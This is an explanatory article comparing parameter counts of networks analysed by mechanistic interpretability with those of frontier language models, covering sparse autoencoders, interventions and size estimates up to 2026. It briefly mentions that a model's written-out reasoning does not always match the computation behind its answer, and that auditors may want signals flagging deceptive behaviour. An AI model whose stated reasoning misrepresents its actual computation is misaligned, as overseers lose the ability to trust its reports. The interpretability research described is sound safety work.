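# The size of neural networks studied by mechanistic interpretability compared with the size of frontier models

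## What counts as model size and as mechanistic analysis

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts of the network that produce it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Engineers design a network's general layout and training process but don't write the algorithms it ends up using, so researchers have to study the trained network to find them.

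Researchers began with very small networks, which are easier to analyse. Meanwhile, frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, grew to hundreds of billions of parameters and in some cases to trillions. Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of size. Comparing the sizes of analysed networks and frontier models takes some care, because many recent models have two sizes, and because "analysed" can mean anything from a complete account of a network to a one-word label for something inside it.

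### Parameters, layers and activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is in the hundreds in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it.

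Each layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which then processes each token's vector separately. The MLP uses neurons that each take a weighted sum of the vector and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

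The parameters are the weights in all of these steps, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a layer each time it processes an input.

A transformer's parameters can be counted by multiplying the dimensions of each weight matrix and adding the results. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. Its vectors are 128 numbers long, and it has 4 attention heads and 512 neurons. The embedding has 128 parameters for each of 114 tokens (113 numbers and an equals sign), or 14,592 in total. The three input positions add 384. The attention heads together use four 128 by 128 matrices, which add 65,536, and the MLP uses two 128 by 512 matrices, which add 131,072. The unembedding adds another 14,464. The total is about 226,000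 parameters, excluding bias terms, and more than half are in the MLP.

### Total and active parameters

That network uses every parameter to process every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, many parallel MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP of a layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters are all those the model stores, and active parameters are those it uses to process any one token.

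Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its size as 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. If the shared parts hold $s$ billion parameters and each set of experts, one per layer, holds $e$ billion, then $s + 8e = 47$ and $s + 2e = 13$, so $e$ is about 5.7 and $s$ about 1.7. (The guide's own split, with 5 billion shared and 5.25 billion per expert, would make 15.5 billion active rather than 13.) Using only two experts at a time reduces computation but not memory, since a machine running the model must still hold all 47 billion parameters.

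Newer models take the idea much further. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot reported 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters in *Kimi K2* (2025), and 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active in *Kimi K3* (2026). Each token therefore uses less than 4% of Kimi K3's parameters. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how the router in each mixture-of-experts layer scores 896 experts and selects the top 16. Two further experts run for every token. Each of the 896 experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, about 33 million parameters in total. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, all but one with experts, so these experts contain roughly 2.7 trillion parameters. Nearly all of the model's parameters are therefore in experts that any given token mostly skips.

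The relevant parameter count depends on the claim. An explanation of how Kimi K3 processes a single token must cover the 104 billion parameters active for that token, while a claim to understand the whole network must cover all 2.8 trillion, because the next token may go to different experts.

### Four grades of depth

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check whether the description is right. For a comparison of sizes, an analysis counts as mechanistic if it makes a claim about something inside the network. This excludes tests of a model's answers alone. It also excludes reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because that reasoning is output too, and experiments have shown that it does not always match the computation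 behind the answer.

Few analyses complete all three steps for a whole network. Those that do belong to the deepest grade, an account of every part that matters to the network's behaviour and how the parts fit together. The standard example is the addition network. Nanda and colleagues showed that it turns each number into a rotation and adds by combining the rotations.

The next grade down is a circuit for one behaviour, a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They found 26 attention heads that account for most of the model's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper does not explain the model's other abilities.

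A feature dictionary is an inventory of the features found in a model's activations. A feature is a direction in activation space, or sometimes a single neuron, that responds to one recognisable thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and found one feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a dictionary covers a great many topics, but it describes only activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that explaining the weights, which turn one set of activations into the next, takes further work.

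The shallowest grade is reading activations, which means translating the activations for some input into a label or a sentence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer free-form questions about activations, and tried the method on a Claude Haiku model, among others. The oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study and receives the activation vectors as input along with the question.

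An activation oracle's answers need to be read with caution. They can omit a concept that is present in the activations, a failure that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines. They can also be too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

An analysis with a shallow grade can still be useful. The grades rank how much of the network a successful analysis explains, not how useful it is. For example, an auditor may want a crude signal that flags deceptive behaviour even if it also flags mere mentions of deception.

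### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons stand for one thing, but a dictionary is needed because many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron, in a small language model trained for the study, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

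The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions, but when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it seem slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

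*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect on purpose by training tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent from four inputs in five, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

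Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 registers as 0.31 on each neighbour and as −0.81 on each of the two features farther away. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, removes the −0.81s. The 0.31s remain as interference unless the network filters them out some other way.

The superposition hypothesis is less certain for large models than its frequent use suggests. The toy-model researchers wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on/off neuron in a world with four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it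 fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, even though no features overlap as directions. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful, and it has since faced a new challenge.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is at least roughly right, an activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a long list, and one can try to recover that list. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, does this in three steps.

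The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ acts as a detector for one feature, $b_e$ sets the thresholds, and the ReLU switches off every feature whose score is negative. The vector $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

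$$x' = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, so $x'$ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant $b_d$. Finally, training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total feature strength, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each $f_i$ by the length of its decoder column. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

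In a small example, the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ spaced evenly around a circle. The detectors use the same directions, and both biases are zero. For the activation $x = (2, 0.5)$, the three detectors give 2, −0.57 and −1.43. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so $f = (2, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns $x' = (2, 0)$. The squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 1 and the loss is 1.25.

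A different encoder could have reproduced $x$ exactly by using the first feature at 2.29 and the second at 0.58. But the penalty would then rise to 1.43, so at this value of $\lambda$ the autoencoder has a lower loss if it uses one feature and gets the activation slightly wrong. If $\lambda$ were lowered to 0.1, the exact version would have the lower loss, 0.29 against 0.45. The reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$, and it may or may not contain what the researcher was looking for.

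Real dictionaries are larger. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations to break down a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The features have no names at first, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and proposes a description, which may be wrong. One autoencoder normally covers one place in one layer, so a dictionary for the middle of a model does not directly describe the beginning or the end.

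### Testing an explanation by intervention

Convincing explanations of how a network works have turned out to be false often enough that researchers want to test them. They usually do this by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

One way is to swap a component's activation for the one it has on another input. For example, researchers can record a component's activation while a model processes "the capital of Italy is" and insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. Sharkey and colleagues, who use this example, note that both prompts ask for a city, so the swap cannot show which components carry the information that the answer should be a city.

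The other way is to remove, or ablate, a component. This can be done by setting its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, probably because later parts of the network rely on the component's average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with other names. Ablation strongly supported Nanda and colleagues' claim that the addition network uses rotations at only five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

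The effects of removing components were harder to interpret in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that do not normally do this took over. A weak effect after removal is therefore poor evidence that a component does not matter. Partly for this reason, they tested whether their circuit performed the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), included every component the model uses for the task (completeness) and included nothing else (minimality). The circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

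Researchers can apply the same procedure to single features. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When they removed the feature, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic text that followed. When they held it at its maximum while the model generated text, the output changed as one would expect of an Arabic-script feature. A probe or an oracle alone does not establish that activations affect the output. A probe can succeed on activations that have no effect, so checking for one requires an intervention.

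### Size ratio, release lag and the place of a case on the chart

The size ratio is the number of parameters in the largest frontier model of a period divided by the number in the analysed model. If the largest model has a trillion parameters and the analysed model has 10 billion, the ratio is 100. Both numbers are total parameters unless stated otherwise, because comparing one model's total parameters with another's active parameters can change the ratio by a factor of thirty.

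These sizes are best plotted on a logarithmic scale, on which every factor of ten takes up the same distance. Kimi K3 has about 12 million times as many parameters as the addition network, so on a linear chart one metre tall with Kimi K3 at the top, the addition network would sit less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre above the bottom. A logarithmic scale also makes relative size easy to read, because the vertical distance between two models is the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. If the frontier and the analysed models both grow tenfold, that distance stays the same, whereas on a linear scale it would grow tenfold.

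Release lag is the time between a model's release and the first published mechanistic analysis of it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on March 4, 2024, and Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for it on May 21, 78 days later. They work at Anthropic, and a developer can start analyzing its own model at any time, while outside researchers have to wait until they have the weights. Lags for open and closed models are therefore not fully comparable.

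Neither number measures the depth of the analysis. A team could bring the size ratio down to 1 by training a single probe on the largest model. Each case on the chart therefore needs four entries besides its date: the model, the layers or components analysed, the behaviour, and how complete the explanation is. Sharkey and colleagues similarly separate the depth of a description from the share of the network and the range of tasks it covers. The height of a case on the chart is the size of the whole model, even if the analysis covered only one layer, and its grade has to appear next to it.

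The circuit analysis of GPT-2 small covers all twelve layers but only the attention heads. It deals with one kind of sentence, and its explanation passes some of the tests. The analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet covers the middle layer and does not target a particular behaviour. Its dictionaries account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Claude 3 Sonnet's size is harder to determine because Anthropic did not publish it.

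## How large frontier models have been, 2019 to 2026

Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is typical of companies that sell access to closed models. Until 2022, OpenAI and Google published the parameter counts of their leading language models. From GPT-4 onwards, almost every figure for a closed model comes from outside the company that trained it. A size counts here as disclosed if the developer gave it, estimated if an outsider worked it out by a stated method, and rumoured if it goes back to leaks or unnamed sources.

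### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Google's PaLM reached 540 billion in April 2022. The developers disclosed all three figures. All three models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, so their total and active parameter counts are the same.

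PaLM had fewer parameters than the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.6 trillion parameters that Google researchers had trained in 2021. The Switch Transformer used only a small part of its parameters for each token and was not among the most capable general models, so it does not belong in a series of frontier models.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is usually said to have 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an article for the research group Epoch AI, uses the figure without comment. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* describes a size of about 2 trillion as rumoured, and connects it with slides on which Nvidia's chief executive showed a model that large. Nvidia designs chips around its customers' models, so it may well know their size.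 The commenter adds that a model of this size would have been a sensible use of the computing power available in 2022. This is decent support for a rumour, but any error in the figure would carry over into most later estimates, which take GPT-4 as their reference point.

If the figure is right, GPT-4 was ten times the size of GPT-3 and came 33 months later. At that pace, frontier models would have reached about 8 trillion parameters by December 2024. Erdil, who rounds this to nearly 10 trillion, argued that they had instead become smaller. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

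### How speed and price limit a model's size

Neither company had published these sizes. Erdil inferred them from how fast the companies served their models and how much they charged.

A language model produces one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, which can each read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, take 23 milliseconds to read 1.8 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so no user can receive more than about 43 tokens per second. With 200 billion parameters, the limit is about 380. Real speeds are lower because the chips also have to compute and exchange results. A mixture-of-experts design raises the limit by less than the active parameter count suggests, because different users' tokens go to different experts and a busy server has to read most of the experts at every step.

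The price per token depends on how many users share each reading of the weights. At Erdil's assumed price of $3 per hour for each chip, the 16 chips cost $48 per hour. Ten users receiving 43 tokens per second each would get about 1.5 million tokens in that hour, at $31 per million tokens. With a hundred users the cost would fall to about $3 per million, but the extra work would slow everyone down. A company can therefore serve a large model quickly or cheaply, so a model that is both fast and cheap is probably small.

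OpenAI served the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using Epoch's internal model of serving costs, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, or about 200 billion parameters. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, so the range is roughly 100 to 400 billion.

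Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has weaker support. The model ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil concedes that a very well optimised system might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss, so his estimate depends on Anthropic having charged well above its costs. He also points out that Sonnet hardly slowed down on inputs of 100,000 tokens. He concludes that frontier models had shrunk by about an order of magnitude, which fits GPT-4o (a ninth of GPT-4's size) better than Sonnet (a little under a quarter).

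Open models provide more direct evidence because their sizes are disclosed. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark index. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. These results show that a model much smaller than GPT-4 could match its performance by late 2024, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their own models that small.

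A newer method, from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, so it needs no assumptions about chips or profit margins. A parameter can store only a limited number of bits, and a fact that cannot be worked out from other facts must take up some of them, so a model's factual recall sets a minimum for its size. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and was run on 201 models from 27 developers.

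Its results are also coarse. Each tenfold increase in parameter count adds about the same amount to the factual capacity score, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated size. Safety training that makes models quick to refuse also makes them look smaller than they are. The study therefore gives ranges for closed models, and only lower limits for the heavily safety-tuned ones. It puts the uncertainty of size estimates based on price and speed at a factor of two or more.

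### Why the models shrank, and for how long

Erdil's main explanation is demand. The computing needed to train a model grows with its active parameters times its training tokens, while the computing needed to answer users grows with its active parameters times the tokens it serves. Before ChatGPT, developers mostly tried to get the best model for a given training budget. Once many millions of people were using the models, developers could save computing overall by training a smaller model on more text than would be best for the training budget alone. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a version with 70 billion parameters, but the training data grew from 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. Developers could also distil a large model into a small one, for example by training the small one on text generated by the large one.

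A change in theory had a similar effect. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training data. According to these formulas, most extra computing should go toward more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times as much computing, a model should be nearly 30 times as large under the 2020 laws, but only 10 times as large under Chinchilla's.

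The other two reasons are reasoning models and synthetic data. A model that writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token it shows has to be fast, and smaller models are faster. Developers had also begun using compute to generate better training text, which increases the compute used for training without making the model larger.

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to Chinchilla's scaling laws could happen only once and another such jump in demand was unlikely. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

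The first forecast is hard to score because developers mostly kept their models' sizes secret. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was large by all accounts. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, which would make them larger than GPT-4. But *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Epoch estimated that GPT-5, which Erdil had named as an example of the coming generation, took less computing to pretrain than GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Less pretraining does not necessarily mean fewer parameters, but it makes a much larger model unlikely. The largest disclosed size of 2025 among the models considered here, Kimi K2's 1 trillion parameters, was also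 below GPT-4's.

The article gives two reasons for the delay. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. On the earlier trend, GPT-5 would have required a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ operations, which would have occupied at least 200,000 of those chips. Developers had also found that training existing models to reason brought similar gains for much less money. Both reasons were temporary, and the return to growth that Erdil predicted is easier to document in 2026 than in 2025.

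### The models of 2026

The most reliable figure for 2026 is the 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot disclosed for Kimi K3, about one and a half times the reported size of GPT-4. Later analyses of the Kimi models can therefore cite a known size. Some closed models from the same year outperform Kimi K3, but they are not necessarily larger.

GPT-6 Astra is rumored to have 10 trillion parameters. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article carried by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in August 2026, attributed this figure to a leaker on X. Other claims in the article have not held up well. It predicted an August release for Astra, which came out in September. It also described every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5 as further training on a base from the time of GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with pretraining results that OpenAI published in November.

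Reports about Astra's training make a size of 10 trillion parameters plausible but don't establish it. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. For GPT-4, the Transformer article cites leaked data pointing to 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, and it rates Nvidia's H100 as about three times as good as those. If Astra's chips were no better than H100s, its training used roughly 13 times as much computing as GPT-4's. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model's size grows with the square root of its training computing, which would make Astra about 3.6 times as large as GPT-4, or 6.5 trillion parameters. Better chips would raise this estimate, and training on more data than the rule prescribes would lower it.

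One news report implies that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first made available to selected users in April 2026, has roughly 10 trillion parameters. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* says that the Chinese company's model, with up to 10 trillion parameters, could come near the scale of Mythos. The article assumes the size of Mythos, and the ByteDance model is itself undisclosed. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treats as some evidence that it is about five times larger. This inference requires profit margins and sparsity to have stayed the same.

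Prices from later in the year show that price has become weak evidence of a model's size. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* gives the same price for Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. The original GPT-4 cost $60. If price were proportional to size, all of these newer models would have fewer than 1.8 trillion parameters, and a model with 10 trillion would cost about $330. To serve a model that large for $50, cheaper computing and greater sparsity would together have to cut the price by a factor of nearly seven. That is plausible over three and a half years, given that Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token, so a $50 price could fit either a dense model of moderate size or a huge sparse one.

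Erdil's second forecast is on course even if the rumours are true. Growth from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters to 10 trillion would be a little over threefold, and the three years he allowed for a tenfold increase don't end until 2028.

### What 10^26 training operations allow

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This figure limits how large those models could be, but doesn't give their parameter counts. It appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about how developers might agree to slow down.

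The number of operations limits the number of active parameters. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training it then has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations by this formula. Anthropic does not say how much text it uses, but 50 trillion tokens is a reasonable assumption for a recent model. In that case

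$$N < \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 5 \times 10^{13}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{11}$$

or about 330 billion active parameters.

The limit depends heavily on the assumed amount of text. It would be 1.1 trillion parameters with 15 trillion tokens, and 167 billion with 100 trillion. It would also be lower if some of the computing was not used for pretraining. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the computing figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

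The bound limits total parameters much less tightly. A model with 330 billion active parameters would have about 2.6 trillion in total if it used one in eight for each token, and about 8.9 trillion if it were as sparse as Kimi K3. Training Kimi K3 on the same assumed 50 trillion tokens would have taken only about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A model with several trillion parameters can therefore be trained with well under Kaplan's figure.

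Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, first guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. After Anthropic's statement, he lowered the parameter count to about 450 billion in a comment on backslashN's post. He assumed 60 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. His compute estimate is below $10^{26}$, even though his parameter estimate is above 330 billion. He also assumes that about one parameter in eight is active, which would put the total at 3.6 trillion. If Mythos were five times as large as that, it would have 18 trillion parameters, nearly twice the rumoured figure. The guesses about Anthropic's models are too inconsistent for any of them to count as confirmed.

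Kaplan's statement concerns most of the year's releases, so it may not cover the largest models. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable could have taken more than $10^{26}$ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | Disclosed |
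| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | Rumoured, widely accepted |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Estimated, within a factor of two |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Estimated, less certain |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Disclosed in a remark by Musk |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | Disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 2025–2026 | about 3.6 trillion | Estimated, little more than a guess |
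| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Disclosed |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | about 10 trillion | Rumoured |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 10 trillion | Rumoured |

Any size ratio for 2026 needs two versions, one using Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and one using the rumoured 10 trillion. These figures differ by a factor of 3.6, which is small compared with the difference in size between a toy network and any of these models. But the choice of figure could affect whether the gap between studied models and frontier models appears to have narrowed in the last year or two.

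### Parameters and perplexity as measures of capability

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models with more parameters were usually more capable. That connection has since weakened, partly because training has become more efficient. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Sparsity has also weakened the connection, since two models with the same total number of parameters can differ greatly in how many they use per token. And reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without adding parameters.

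In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed using perplexity to compare models and set common limits on their development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each position in an unseen text, the model assigns a probability $p$ to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of $-\ln p$, and a lower value means better predictions.

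On OpenAI's own code, which the company uses as its main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's most advanced models have since scored below 0.8. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. One recent model scored 0.76, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics when they reached this level.

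These numbers also show that predictive ability has become less closely tied to size. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that Kaplan's article puts GPT-4o at about 0.904. This means GPT-4o predicts the test text about as well as GPT-4 did, with perhaps a ninth of the parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that the comparison may not be exact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between the two models. He also observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. Larger models could explain part of that improvement. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but does not say how parameter counts changed.

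Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity as GPT-4o, but they score higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities. IT之家 gives the scores as 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal pretraining results but score 130, 133 and 140.

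Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and several others. Developers test on different texts, so their scores are comparable only when they share a test. Microsoft did this when it measured its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, since no model could predict every token with certainty. As scores approach that minimum, progressively smaller improvements may represent larger gains in ability.

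A more basic limitation is that perplexity cannot be used to compare every analysed network with frontier models. A network that adds numbers or recognises images does not predict text, so it has no score on OpenAI's test. It does have a parameter count, which still measures how much there is to explain, even though it is now only a loose guide to what a model can do.

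## Toy networks and the InceptionV1 vision model

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers entered in a 2014 competition under the name GoogLeNet. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI later tried to understand it neuron by neuron, and much of the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability comes from that project.

Published figures for InceptionV1's size disagree. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the parameters of every layer, and these add up to 6.8 million. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) rounds this to 7 million. *Towards Better Exploiting Convolutional Neural Networks for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2016) gives about 5 million, which matches the remark by Szegedy and colleagues that their network had 12 times fewer parameters than the 60-million-parameter AlexNet. The layer-by-layer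 count is more reliable, and it makes AlexNet about nine times as large as InceptionV1.

GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had about 26,000 times as many parameters as InceptionV1. GPT-2, from the year before, had only about 220 times as many. The difference between GPT-3 and InceptionV1 is smaller when measured in neurons, which Olah's team studied. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, and GPT-3 has about 470 times as many, with 49,152 in each of its 96 layers, or 4.7 million in total.

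### How to show that a neuron detects curves

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their most thoroughly tested example is a family of neurons in the early layer 3b. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation.

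The photographs that activate a neuron most can be misleading evidence of what it detects. For one of the curve neurons, many of these photographs show clocks, so a hasty observer might call it a clock detector. Feature visualization avoids this problem by starting from noise and adjusting the image, step by step, to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, this produces an image of a curve. The image is causal evidence because everything in it is there for its effect on the neuron.

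In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of these neurons. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. His labels matched the activations well where these were strong. The team also rotated photographs and found that as one neuron's response weakened, that of the neuron for the next orientation grew. Simple drawings of curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

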